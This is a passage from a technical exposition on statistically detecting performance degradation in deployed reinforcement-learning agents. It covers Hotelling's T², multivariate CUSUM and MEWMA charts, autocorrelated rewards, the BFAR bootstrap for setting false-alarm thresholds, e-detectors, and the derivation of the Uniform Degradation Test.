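T² = (d₁ + d₂)² / 3.6 + (d₁ − d₂)² / 0.4,

where 3.6 is the variance of the sum and 0.4 is the variance of the difference. The sum varies a lot from one healthy episode to the next, so a shift of 2 in the sum is unremarkable. The difference varies little, so a shift of 2 in the difference is strong evidence that something has changed.

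Points with the same T² form an ellipse on a plot of d₁ against d₂. In this example, the ellipse is three times as long in the direction of a joint change as in the direction of a mixed one. The square root of T² for a single observation is the Mahalanobis distance. Before Hotelling, Karl Pearson had measured the distance between two populations by adding up squared standardised differences, ignoring correlation. That sum is 2 for both the joint fall and the mixed change. Hotelling suspected that Pearson had thought of a statistic like T² but was put off by the work of inverting the covariance matrix by hand.

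Hotelling used the bombs to explain why an ellipse is a good boundary. Bombs tended to miss by more across the direction of flight (deflection error) than along it (range error), so they landed in an elliptical pattern. If the test accepts every bomb inside a boundary that contains 99% of normal bombs, an ellipse of constant T² has a smaller area than a circle, because it covers the places where normal bombs land most densely. A faulty bomb could land almost anywhere, so it is more likely to land inside the larger circle and pass as normal.

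T² is useful for monitoring an agent because it can detect a change that leaves the average the same. In the mixed example, the average stays at its expected value, so the Mean test would never raise an alarm, however large the change became. Such a change may be harmless, or it may be the first sign of a fault that will later lower the average.

### The cost of looking in every direction

T² does not depend on the sign of a change. A joint rise of one unit gives 1.11, the same as a joint fall of one unit, so an agent that improves enough will also set off the alarm. An operator who worries only about deterioration could ignore alarms when the average has risen. With normal data, this removes half of the false alarms, so the operator can lower the threshold to the 10% level, 4.61, and still have a false alarm rate of 5%.

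The lower threshold helps a little. T² now raises an alarm when both halves are 2.04 units low, compared with 2.32 under the original threshold, but the Mean test raises one at 1.56. Most of the gap remains because T² must also allow for chance variation in the difference between the two halves, which the Mean test doesn't use.

The T² test becomes less likely to detect a fault in one metric as unaffected metrics are added. When nothing has changed and the covariance matrix Σ is known, T² averages p, the number of metrics, and the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 for one metric to 18.3 for ten and 55.8 for forty. Suppose the metrics are independent and a fault lowers only one of them, by three standard errors. A T² test on that metric alone detects the fault 85% of the time. With nine unaffected metrics included, the test detects it a little under half the time, and with 39, about a quarter of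 the time. Adding a metric never lowers T², but each unaffected metric raises it by only 1 on average, and the threshold rises by more than that.

Extra metrics can still help if they are correlated with the one that changes. Suppose the fault lowers only the first half of the episode by three units and leaves the second half at its reference mean. On its own, the first half gives a T² of 9. With the second half included, T² is 9 / 0.36 = 25, because an episode with such a bad start would normally have a bad second half too. The threshold rises only from 3.84 to 5.99, so the probability of detection rises from 85% to over 99%.

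Whether T² is a good test therefore depends on what the operator knows about the change. Hotelling cites proofs by P. L. Hsu, J. B. Simaika and Abraham Wald that, under various conditions, no better test is possible. Broadly, the proofs consider tests that have to work equally well for changes in all directions, or well on average over them. Hotelling also accepted that one might find a better boundary than the ellipse for a precisely defined defect. An operator interested only in deterioration can rule out many of the directions of change that T² tests for, even though "deterioration" isn't a precise definition.

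As with CUSUM, an alarm doesn't prove that any mean has moved. If every variance and covariance in the example doubled, about 22% of episodes would exceed the 5% threshold with no change in the means. If the variances stayed at 1 but the two halves became uncorrelated, about 30% would.

### Estimating the covariance matrix

A covariance matrix for p metrics has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries. For the 1,000 time-steps of a HalfCheetah episode, the operator must therefore estimate 500,500 variances and covariances from reference episodes. With 1,000 episodes or fewer, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse because some combinations of time-steps have zero variance in the sample. Computing T² would then require dividing by zero. MathWorld's *Hotelling's T-Squared Test* describes the test as unsuitable without modification when the dimension is too large for the sample.

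Having just enough episodes for an inverse isn't sufficient either. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*, a review of the field, give the threshold for one new observation when the means and covariances come from m reference observations:

p(m + 1)(m − 1) / (m(m − p)) × F(p, m − p),

with F at its 95th percentile for a 5% false alarm rate. The table applies this formula to the two-metric example and to an episode that the operator has divided into 40 intervals.

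| Reference episodes | Threshold, 2 metrics | Threshold, 40 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 | 532 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 106 |
| 300 | 6.1 | 66.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 56.0 |
| Covariance known | 6.0 | 55.8 |

With two metrics, estimating the covariance matrix from 50 reference episodes works nearly as well as knowing it exactly. With 40 intervals and 50 episodes, the threshold is almost ten times as high as it would be with a known covariance matrix, so the test can detect only very large changes. It is worse to use the chi-square threshold, which treats the estimated matrix as exact. For 40 intervals that threshold is 55.8, and with 100 reference episodes it would trigger an alarm on about 72% of healthy episodes.

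The trouble comes mostly from the small eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. These are the variances along the short axes of the ellipse, and T² divides by them, so an error in one of them has a large effect on T². In the two-metric example, suppose the true correlation is 0.8 but the reference sample gives 0.9. The estimated variance of the difference is then 0.2 instead of 0.4, and T² for the mixed change doubles from 10 to 20. T² for the joint fall hardly moves, from 1.11 to 1.05. Underestimating a small variance also inflates T² in healthy episodes, which causes false alarms unless the threshold is raised.

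Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, describe how large these errors become. Suppose the metrics are independent with equal variances, so all the true eigenvalues are equal. If y is the ratio of metrics to observations, then in large samples the ratio of the largest to the smallest estimated eigenvalue approaches

(1 + √y)² / (1 − √y)².

This ratio is about 1.5 for y = 0.01, 3.7 for y = 0.1 and over 3,000 for y = 0.93. Greenberg and Mannor's 10,000 reference episodes in HalfCheetah would give y = 0.1 if the test used all 1,000 time-steps separately. Even with that much data, some directions would look nearly four times as variable as others when all had the same true variance.

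One remedy is to average adjacent time-steps. Greenberg and Mannor did this before applying any of their tests, to reduce the estimation error. They reduced the 1,000 rewards of a HalfCheetah episode to 40 averages over 25 time-steps each, which cuts the number of distinct entries in the covariance matrix from 500,500 to 820. With 10,000 reference episodes, y is then 0.004 and the ratio of eigenvalues in Bai and Saranadasa's formula is about 1.3. But averaging over 25 time-steps shrinks a fault that affects only 5 of them to a fifth of its size, and a fall and a rise within the same interval can cancel out.

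Another remedy, shrinkage, keeps all the metrics but pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one. The operator might take 90% of the sample matrix and 10% of a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For standardised metrics, this reduces every correlation by a tenth and keeps every eigenvalue at or above 0.1, so the inverse always exists. In the two-metric example, T² for the mixed change drops from 10 to about 7.1, which is still above 5.99. Shrinkage makes the estimates more stable but the test less sensitive in the most informative directions. The F and chi-square distributions no longer apply exactly, so the operator must find the threshold by simulation or by resampling the reference data.

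Bai and Saranadasa proposed a test that doesn't invert the covariance matrix. It compares two samples, of N₁ and N₂ observations, through

M = |x̄₁ − x̄₂|² − (1/N₁ + 1/N₂) tr S,

where |x̄₁ − x̄₂|² is the ordinary squared distance between the two mean vectors, and tr S is the sum of the estimated variances. The second term is the squared distance to expect by chance, so M is zero on average when the means are equal. Dividing M by an estimate of its standard deviation gives a statistic that is approximately standard normal when there are many metrics.

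In Bai and Saranadasa's simulations with 40 independent normal metrics and samples of 25 and 20, their new test detected a moderate shift 89% of the time, compared with 13% for Hotelling's T². For the largest shift they tried, the rates were 100% and 33%. With only 4 metrics, the rates for the moderate shift were 75% and 65%. They conclude that their test is no worse than Hotelling's even with 4 metrics, but the comparison isn't quite fair. With no shift, their test raised a false alarm 6.9% of the time, compared with 4.2% for T², so part of its lead came from a looser threshold.

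The new test also lacks two advantages of T². First, it misses the mixed change in the two-metric example. With a known covariance matrix, the squared distance is 2 for both the joint fall and the mixed change, as in Pearson's measure. The value expected by chance is also 2, so M is zero in both cases. Second, the new test depends on the metrics' units, so a metric with a large variance can dominate the others. The test seems most useful when reference data are scarce. An operator who has thousands of reference episodes and averages the rewards into a few dozen intervals can estimate the covariance matrix well enough to use T².

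### Charts with memory

T² uses only the data in its current window. If the operator computes it for each episode separately with the threshold of 5.99, and the true means of both halves of the episode fall by one unit, about 14% of episodes then exceed the threshold. The average run length therefore falls from 20 episodes to 7. A longer window helps, but the operator must then choose its length, as with the Mean test. An easier fix is to keep single-episode T² and add rules that respond to runs of fairly high values. Bersimis and colleagues report that one set of such rules shortens the average delay for moderate shifts by about 25% at the same false alarm rate. They also review several charts that accumulate evidence across observations.

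Healy's chart, from 1987, is for an operator who knows in which direction the means will move. Let μ₁ be the expected mean vector after the change, and let λ² = (μ₁ − μ₀)′Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which is the T² of the expected shift itself. The chart follows

C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + a′(x_i − μ₀) − λ/2), with a′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)′Σ⁻¹ / λ.

The term a′(x_i − μ₀) is a weighted sum of the metrics. It has variance 1, and its mean is 0 before the change and λ after it. The chart is therefore an ordinary CUSUM with an allowance of λ/2, and all the run-length results still apply. For a joint fall of one unit in the two-metric example, λ is 1.05 and the weights are equal, so the chart is a CUSUM of the average. When the time-steps of an episode have different variances, a uniform fall leads to unequal weights, proportional to those in Greenberg and Mannor's test for uniform deterioration. Like the Mean test, a chart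 for a joint fall cannot detect a mixed change, because the weighted sum still averages zero.

Crosier proposed two charts in 1988 for detecting changes in an unknown direction. The simpler one takes the square root of T² for each observation, subtracts an allowance and accumulates the result as in CUSUM. The other adds each new vector of differences to a running total and measures the total's length as a Mahalanobis distance. It resets the total to zero if this length is at most k, and otherwise shortens it by k. It raises an alarm when the remaining length exceeds a threshold b.

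The joint fall shows why the vector chart has shorter delays than the simpler chart. Suppose every episode is exactly one unit low in both halves, so that each vector of differences has a length of √1.11 = 1.05. For the simpler chart, Crosier found that the best allowance is close to the square root of the number of metrics, here √2 = 1.41. Each episode then contributes 1.05 − 1.41 = −0.36, so the sum stays at zero. In the vector chart with k = 0.5, the total grows by 0.55 per episode and passes a threshold of 5 at the tenth. The vector chart can use a small allowance because random deviations point in different directions and tend to cancel, whereas the simpler chart adds their lengths, which are always positive.

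Lowry and colleagues introduced a third approach in 1992, the multivariate exponentially weighted moving average (MEWMA). It smooths the vectors of differences with

z_i = r(x_i − μ₀) + (1 − r)z_{i−1},

where r is between 0 and 1, and then applies the T² formula to z_i with the covariance matrix of z_i. The weight of each past observation shrinks by a factor of 1 − r at every step. With r = 1 there is no memory and the chart is the same as T². After many observations, the covariance matrix of z_i is r/(2 − r) times Σ. For r = 0.1 that is Σ/19, so a lasting joint fall of one unit eventually contributes 19 × 1.11 = 21 to the statistic, instead of 1.11. After ten episodes it already contributes about 9. Lowry and colleagues set the threshold by simulation.

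Bersimis and colleagues report that MEWMA detects changes at least as quickly as Crosier's vector chart, and they describe the two families as performing similarly overall. MEWMA can react slowly if z_i is on the opposite side from the change when it begins, for example when performance deteriorates after a run of unusually good episodes. Bersimis and colleagues mention running an ordinary T² chart alongside it for that reason. Like T², Crosier's charts and the standard MEWMA ignore the sign of a change. Fassò later developed a one-sided MEWMA, which suits an operator looking only for deterioration.

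### Tracing an alarm to its components

When the Mean test raises an alarm, the operator knows that the average has fallen, but a T² alarm shows only that the vector as a whole is unusual. The operator can then check each metric separately, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of metrics. For two metrics and a 5% rate, the limits are 2.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean. In the mixed example, the two halves of the episode are each only one standard deviation from their means, so neither exceeds its limits, and the alarm came from their combination.

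Mason and colleagues split T² into parts that add up to it, and Bersimis and colleagues consider this the most promising method of interpretation. The first part tests one metric on its own. Each later part tests another metric against the value predicted from the metrics before it. In the mixed example, the first half of the episode is one unit low and contributes 1² / 1 = 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the predicted value for the second half is 0.8 units low. The second half is actually one unit high, so the prediction is off by 1.8. The variance of the prediction error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the second part is 1.8² / 0.36 = 9. The two parts add up to 10, and nearly all of it comes from the second half being better than predicted. For the joint fall, the parts are 1 and 0.11.

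Hawkins proposed predicting each metric from all the others and tracking each standardised prediction error with its own CUSUM. In the mixed example, the errors are −3 for the first half and +3 for the second. Because the errors keep their signs, the operator can see which metric is worse than expected and which is better. Another way to split T² is to use principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the metrics. With two metrics, these are the sum and the difference, which are easy to understand, but with 40 intervals many of them may have no obvious meaning.

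Mason's method is laborious with many metrics, because the parts of T² depend on the order in which one takes the metrics, and p metrics have p! possible orders. For 40 intervals, that is about 8 × 10⁴⁷. Bersimis and colleagues describe a computing scheme that greatly reduces the work, and a related method by Wierda for metrics that have a natural order. The intervals of an episode have a natural order, since each can be predicted from those before it. Suppose a simulated cheetah stumbles in the twelfth interval and runs slowly from then on. Its rewards are low in every later interval, but if slow running normally persists, they are close to what one would predict from the stumble. The twelfth part of T² is then large and the later parts are small, so the operator knows to look at the twelfth interval.

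## Correlated rewards and the setting of alarm thresholds

An agent's rewards violate the assumptions behind the textbook thresholds for all three tests, so an operator who uses those thresholds can get far more false alarms than planned.

### Why neighbouring rewards break the formulas

A simulated cheetah that is running fast at one time-step is usually still running fast at the next, so its rewards are correlated. Greenberg and Mannor measured these correlations for a trained HalfCheetah agent, using rewards averaged over 25 time-steps, and found that they lasted for hundreds of time-steps. The strength of the correlation between two rewards depended on their position in the episode as well as the distance between them. The variance of the rewards kept changing until the end of the episode.

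The mean reward also changes during an episode. The reward in HalfCheetah depends mostly on speed, so a robot that starts from rest receives little reward until it accelerates. A CUSUM that compares every reward with one overall average would climb at the start of every healthy episode. The operator can prevent this by standardising each reward with the reference mean and standard deviation for its time-step, but the rewards will still be correlated.

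The simplest model of correlation is first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each value equals a fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise. With φ = 0.5, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5, values two steps apart 0.25, and so on. Adding up the cells of the covariance matrix gives the variance of a long average:

(σ² / n) × (1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …)) = 3σ² / n.

This is three times the variance for independent data. A textbook 5% threshold lies 1.645 standard errors below the mean, but the true standard error is √3 times as large as the textbook one, so the threshold is only 0.95 true standard errors below the mean. A healthy system falls below it 17% of the time. A longer window doesn't lower this rate, because the variance is still three times the value for independent data.

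| Autocorrelation φ | Variance of a long average, relative to independent data | True false alarm rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 35% |

Lowering the threshold restores the false alarm rate but reduces power. In the example with 100 tasks a day, if the results of neighbouring tasks had an autocorrelation of 0.5, the daily threshold would have to drop from 73.4% to 68.6%. The chance of detecting a fall to 75% on a given day would then drop from 36% to 20%.

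### CUSUM on correlated data

Correlation affects CUSUM more than the Mean test because CUSUM reacts to runs of poor results, and correlation produces such runs by chance. R. A. Johnson and M. Bagshaw studied the problem in 1974. The settings from the worked series, k = 0.5 and b = 4, give one false alarm about every 340 observations when the observations are independent. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, a rough calculation gives one about every 60. Raising b also becomes less effective, because the ARL with no change grows in proportion to e^(b/3) instead of e^b. The operator has to raise b to about 8.5 to get back to 340, which roughly doubles the delay in detecting a fall of one standard deviation.

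Later work made such calculations more exact. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) computes run lengths numerically for an AR(1) process with additional random error, and gives tables for designing the charts. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* derives an approximate formula for a variant of CUSUM on AR(1) data. An operator can use these results to choose b if the AR(1) model fits. It doesn't fit HalfCheetah, because the correlations change during the episode and a single φ cannot describe them.

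### Charting the residuals

Another approach is to remove the correlation before testing. The operator fits a model to healthy data, uses it to forecast each value from the ones before it, and monitors the forecast errors, or residuals. If the model is right, the residuals of a healthy system are independent and the textbook thresholds apply. Alwan and Roberts proposed a chart of this kind in 1988, and *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* compares it with traditional charts.

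The drawback of charting residuals is that the forecasts adapt to the deterioration. Suppose the mean of an AR(1) series with φ = 0.5 falls by one standard deviation. The first residual after the fall is low by the full amount, but the next forecast already takes half of the fall into account, so later residuals are low by only half as much. The residuals' standard deviation is 0.87 times that of the original data, so in units of residual standard deviations, the first residual shifts by 1.15 and all later ones by 0.58. *The Reverse Moving Average Control Chart for Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes* (2003) gives this changing response as the reason it is hard to choose a suitable chart for residuals.

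A lasting shift of 0.58 in independent data is about as hard to detect as a shift of 1 in data whose long averages have three times the variance they would have under independence, since 0.58² is about one third. Residuals therefore offer little advantage when the shift is small and takes many observations to detect. Lu and Reynolds (2001), in *Cusum charts for monitoring an autocorrelated process*, came to a similar conclusion for AR(1) data with additional random error. A CUSUM of the original observations, with a suitable threshold, did as well as a CUSUM of residuals except when the autocorrelation was high and the shift was large. The exception makes sense because the first residual after such a shift is very large. With φ = 0.9 and a fall of three standard deviations, it shifts by nearly seven of its own standard deviations, although later residuals shift by only 0.7.

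Residual charts also depend on the forecasting model. For HalfCheetah, the model would need different coefficients for each part of the episode, and errors in those coefficients would leave some correlation in the residuals.

### Treating each episode as one observation

The operator can avoid modelling the correlation by testing only whole-episode returns, which are often close to independent. If the system runs without resets and so has no episodes, the operator can average rewards over blocks of time instead. With φ = 0.5, the averages of neighbouring 25-step blocks have a correlation of only 0.03. In HalfCheetah, the 40 25-step averages from one episode are strongly correlated, so blocks would have to be much longer for their averages to be close to independent.

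The operator has to wait for the end of each episode and cannot tell when in the episode the rewards fell. Greenberg and Mannor wanted to test during an episode, so they needed thresholds that were valid for correlated rewards and incomplete episodes.

### How BFAR sets a threshold

Greenberg and Mannor's solution is BFAR (Bootstrap for False Alarm Rate control). A bootstrap repeatedly draws artificial samples from recorded data to estimate how a statistic varies. The usual version draws individual observations, which would destroy the correlation between neighbouring rewards. BFAR instead draws whole episodes, which preserves the correlations within each one.

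In HalfCheetah, the operator wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in 50 episodes, with 40 tests per episode and windows of 5 and 50 episodes. BFAR works as follows:

1. Draw 100 episodes at random from the reference data, with replacement, and join them into one artificial stream. The first 50 fill the longest window, and the other 50 represent the monitoring period.
2. Run the full monitoring procedure on the stream without stopping at alarms. At each of the 2,000 test points, compute the test statistic for both windows and convert it to a p-value, the probability that a healthy system gives a result at least as extreme.
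3. Keep only the smallest of the 4,000 p-values.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, and set the threshold at the 5% quantile of the smallest p-values. With 1,000 artificial streams, this is roughly the fiftieth-lowest value.

During real monitoring, the alarm goes off when any p-value is below the threshold. The threshold is chosen so that about 5% of the artificial streams, in which performance never deteriorates, would set it off.

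The p-values come from a second bootstrap. For each window and each position in the episode, the program draws B artificial samples of the right length, ending with an incomplete episode where necessary, and computes the statistic for each. If c of the B values are at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). The program thus compares a test at time-step 300 only with healthy data that also end at time-step 300, which accounts for the changing mean and variance. HalfCheetah requires 80 of these reference distributions, which the program can store and reuse.

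BFAR improves on the Bonferroni correction by accounting for the overlap between tests. Bonferroni would allow each of the 4,000 tests a false alarm rate of 0.00125%, which for a normally distributed statistic means a threshold 4.2 standard deviations below the mean. If BFAR allowed each test a rate of 0.1%, for example, the 4,000 tests would produce false alarms as often as about 51 independent ones, and a threshold 3.1 standard deviations below the mean would be enough.

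BFAR has to run only once, before deployment, and took about 30 minutes per task and test statistic on one processor core. In Greenberg and Mannor's simulations, it kept the false alarm rates of all the tests close to 5%.

### One budget for several tests

The procedure works with any test statistic. A low average gives a small p-value in the Mean test, as does a high T² in Hotelling's test. CUSUM's sum carries over from one time-step to the next, so Greenberg and Mannor ran it continuously, starting one window's length before the monitoring period, and used the same artificial streams to control its false alarms. An operator who runs only a CUSUM can skip the p-values, record the highest value the sum reaches in each artificial stream, and set the alarm threshold b at the 95th percentile of these maxima.

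When several tests run together, their p-values put them on a common scale, which raw statistics such as a T² of 60 and a mean reward of 4.2 don't share. A single threshold on the smallest p-value over all windows and statistics then sets the false-alarm rate of the whole combination at 5%. As with a second lookback window, each added test makes the threshold stricter and reduces the power of the others, but the loss is small if the new test tends to raise false alarms on the same streams as the existing ones.

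Greenberg and Mannor compare this to alpha spending, a method from clinical trials in which each interim test uses up part of a fixed allowance of false alarms. In some trials, most of the allowance is reserved for the final analysis, when all the data are available. Monitoring has no final analysis, so BFAR applies the same threshold throughout.

### Where BFAR can go wrong

BFAR assumes that episodes are i.i.d., which is safe in a simulator that resets after each episode. But a delivery robot's episodes may all be somewhat worse than usual on a rainy day. Drawing episodes at random mixes rainy and dry days, so the artificial streams contain fewer long runs of poor episodes than the real one, and the resulting threshold causes too many false alarms. By the AR(1) calculation, a correlation of 0.2 between successive returns raises the false-alarm rate of a 5% test on a long window to 9%. The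 operator could reduce the problem by resampling whole days instead of single episodes, but would then have fewer units to draw from.

The reference data must also include everything that a healthy system does. Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains a harmless but unusual event that sets off the alarm. A reference set of 300 episodes has a 74% chance of containing no such episode, and BFAR then can't account for the event when it sets the threshold. The event occurs in about 5% of 50-episode periods, so the true false alarm rate would be almost 10% instead of 5%. So although 300 episodes were enough for single tests in HalfCheetah, they are probably too few for thousands of tests, because the threshold then depends on rarer events.

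If the operator uses the same episodes to estimate the covariance matrix and to set the threshold, the threshold can be much too low, because the estimated matrix fits those episodes better than new ones. For example, with 40 intervals, 100 reference episodes and normally distributed data, T² averages about 40 for the reference episodes and 69 for new healthy ones. With 10,000 reference episodes, both averages are close to 40. An operator with few episodes could estimate the matrix from one half and resample the other half to set the threshold.

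If the p-values are too coarse, the monitor can fail in the opposite way and never raise an alarm. No p-value can be smaller than 1 / (B + 1). If more than 5% of the artificial streams reach this minimum, the threshold is also 1 / (B + 1), and no p-value can fall below it. Greenberg and Mannor's program checks for this and stops with an error. To avoid this failure, B must be about 20 times the equivalent number of independent tests. For the 51 in the example, 1,000 samples are just about enough, but 4,000 independent tests would require about 78,000. The alternative is to accept a higher false alarm rate or state the rate over a shorter period.

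With 1,000 artificial streams, the threshold's actual false alarm rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is usually small enough.

### Guarantees without a simulation

BFAR's false alarm rate is an estimate, which is only as good as the reference data. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, took a different approach that guarantees a minimum ARL without resampling. An e-detector is a running total of evidence, M, that starts at zero, never becomes negative and satisfies

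E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule τ for when to stop, as long as the system is healthy. One can think of it as a casino where a new gambler arrives at every time-step with one unit of money and bets that the system has deteriorated. While the system is healthy, the bets are fair or worse, so on average the gamblers together never hold more money than they brought in.

If the alarm goes off when M reaches A, then M is at least A at that moment, so by the inequality the average time to a false alarm is also at least A. This follows without assuming a normal distribution or running a simulation.

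Let L_n be the factor by which a gambler's money changes at step n. Its expected value, given all earlier results, must be at most 1 while the system is healthy. Shin and colleagues give two ways to combine the gamblers:

e-CUSUM: M_n = L_n × max(M_{n−1}, 1)

e-SR: M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1)

Suppose a new gambler with one dollar starts betting at each observation that performance has deteriorated, and observation n multiplies every gambler's money by L_n. The CUSUM-type statistic is the richest gambler's wealth, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the total wealth of all the gamblers. If L_n is a likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the CUSUM-type statistic is the ordinary CUSUM, and an alarm threshold of A becomes Lorden's safe threshold, ln A.

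For results between 0 and 1 with a healthy mean of μ₀, a suitable factor is

L_n = 1 + λ(μ₀ − X_n),

where λ is the size of the bet. With μ₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0.3125, a failure multiplies the money by 1.25 and a pass by 0.9375. These are the likelihood ratios from the pass/fail CUSUM, so that test was an e-detector all along. Its guarantee holds even if some tasks are harder than others, provided the chance of passing the next task, given all earlier results, is never below 80% while the agent is healthy.

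That condition can fail when rewards are positively autocorrelated, because the expected reward after a poor one is then below average even when nothing is wrong. The bet becomes favourable to the gambler, and the guarantee no longer holds. An e-detector for i.i.d. or uncorrelated rewards may therefore not work on HalfCheetah's time-steps. It does work on whole episodes if the operator rescales their returns to lie between 0 and 1, because the returns of independent episodes have the same expected value whatever came before.

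Using the safe threshold can make e-CUSUM much slower to detect a decline. For an ARL of 60,000 tasks, the pass/fail CUSUM needed b = 5.9, but the safe threshold is ln 60,000 = 11.0. The higher threshold increases the delay in detecting a fall to 75% from about 690 tasks to 1,380, or from 7 days to 14. Shin and colleagues recommend e-SR when only the safe threshold is available, because it is never slower than e-CUSUM at the same threshold. In this example, e-SR takes about 750 tasks by an approximate calculation, which is less than a day longer than the CUSUM with b = 5.9.

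The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector with the same threshold, so an operator can combine a bet designed for small falls with one designed for large falls without recalibrating. The average of two e-detectors is at least half the larger one, so averaging increases the delay by at most the time the better detector takes to double, which is about 94 tasks for the fall to 75%.

Shin and colleagues applied their method to the game results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose performance varied so much between seasons that past games were a poor reference. They assumed only that the points difference in a game never exceeded 80 and that the average difference before the change was at most −1. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

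The ARL guarantee can be converted into BFAR's terms. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give the bound

P(false alarm within m observations) ≤ m / A.

With one observation per episode, a threshold of A = 1,000 guarantees at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in 50 episodes. A stricter version limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The gamblers then have to share one unit of starting money, so those who arrive late start with very little. Shin and colleagues note that the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

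### Recent extensions to dependent data

Saha and Ramdas's detector also doesn't require anyone to specify in advance which distributions count as healthy. It computes the evidence against each candidate healthy distribution and keeps the lowest value, so it raises an alarm only when no single candidate explains all the data. This would suit an operator without reference data, but the system has to run normally for a while first, because a change at the beginning looks the same as no change. The main results assume i.i.d. data before and after the change, but an appendix extends the method to a two-state Markov chain, in which the probability of each result depends on the previous one. This version could detect that an agent's failures had started to cluster, even if the overall pass rate was still 80%.

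*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) describes a method that runs a separate e-detector on each of several data streams, which could be different agents or metrics, and applies a multiple-testing rule to the detectors' values at each time. The inequality that defines each e-detector must hold even after other streams have changed. This is harder to satisfy when the streams influence each other, because a fault in one agent may lower the expected results of a healthy one.

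Dependence also makes it harder to find the cause after an alarm. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) gives two methods for estimating when the change happened. One requires evidence that is valid both forwards and backwards in time, which is generally not feasible for dependent data. The other works with any test statistic, and the paper demonstrates it on two-state Markov chains whose transition probabilities before and after the change are known.

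A two-state chain is much simpler than HalfCheetah, whose rewards have long correlations that vary over the episode. An operator of such an agent can get a guaranteed ARL by applying an e-detector to whole episodes, but BFAR is more practical for alarms during an episode if there are enough reference data.

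## How each test weighs the same evidence

When BFAR has given several tests the same false alarm rate, they differ only in how they combine the rewards. In a small example, each episode has two parts whose rewards are uncorrelated and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in the quiet part and 100 in the noisy part. A fault lowers both means by 1. The operator sees four episodes, knows the covariance matrix and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm.

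### Four tests on a two-part episode

Three of the tests add up the two parts with some set of weights, w. If δ is the vector of falls and n the number of episodes, the power of such a test is

Φ(√n × w′δ / √(w′Σw) − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The fraction is the fall in the weighted sum divided by its standard deviation. Logan and Tamhane, in *On O’Brien’s OLS and GLS Tests for Multiple Endpoints*, give the same formula for comparing two equal groups of patients, with √(n/2) in place of √n because both groups' means are then estimates.

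The Mean test gives both parts a weight of 1. The sum falls by 2 and has a variance of 1 + 100 = 101, so the power is

Φ(2 × 2 / √101 − 1.645) = Φ(−1.25) = 11%.

That is barely more than the false alarm rate, because the noisy part supplies 99% of the variance and drowns out the quiet one.

A scaled sum divides each part by its standard deviation, which makes the weights 1 and 0.1. The sum falls by 1.1 and has a variance of 2:

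Φ(2 × 1.1 / √2 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.09) = 46%.

UDT, the Uniform Degradation Test that Greenberg and Mannor propose, divides each part by its variance when the parts are uncorrelated. The weights are 1 and 0.01, the sum falls by 1.01, and its variance is 1 + 0.01² × 100 = 1.01:

Φ(2 × 1.01 / √1.01 − 1.645) = Φ(0.37) = 64%.

UDT gives almost no weight to the noisy part, so a test on the quiet part alone would have almost the same power. The Mean test would perform far better if the operator discarded the noisy part.

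Hotelling's test instead adds squared differences: T² = 4 × (d₁² + d₂² / 100), where d₁ and d₂ are the average differences from the reference means. The fall raises the expected value of T² by 4 × (1 + 1/100) = 4.04, from 2 to 6.04. The 5% threshold is 5.99. After a shift, T² follows the noncentral chi-square distribution, which gives the test 42% power to detect the fall.

The signal is equally strong for Hotelling's test and UDT, since UDT's fall of 2.01 standard deviations, when squared, equals Hotelling's 4.04. Hotelling's test has less power because it tests for more kinds of change. If UDT also had to detect rises, its power would drop from 64% to 52%. Hotelling's test loses another 10 points because it also tests for changes in a second dimension.

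The scaled sum divides each reward by the standard deviation for its time-step, as the CUSUM did in Greenberg and Mannor's agent experiments. The full CUSUM also subtracts an allowance, k, and resets at zero. With k = 0.5, the value they used, on average after the fall the quiet part adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the running sum and the noisy part adds 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Apart from resets, the sum climbs by only 0.1 per episode.

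### Where UDT's weights come from

UDT assumes that the mean reward falls by the same amount, ε, at every time-step. Let d be the vector of differences between one episode's rewards and their reference means, and let **1** be a vector of ones. For normal rewards, the log-likelihood ratio of "fallen by ε" to "healthy" is

−½(d + ε**1**)′Σ⁻¹(d + ε**1**) + ½d′Σ⁻¹d = −ε**1**′Σ⁻¹d − ½ε²**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**.

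Only the term −ε**1**′Σ⁻¹d involves the data. The evidence for a fall therefore depends on a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights

W = **1**′Σ⁻¹,

which are the row sums of the inverse covariance matrix. The lower the weighted sum, the stronger the evidence. Episodes are independent, so their log-likelihood ratios add up, and every complete episode gets the same weights.

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, no test with the same false alarm probability has more power than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Since ε doesn't appear in the weights, the same test is the most powerful for every size of fall. The operator therefore doesn't have to guess the size in advance, as they do when setting CUSUM's allowance. This result assumes normal rewards, an equal fall at every time-step and an unchanged covariance matrix.

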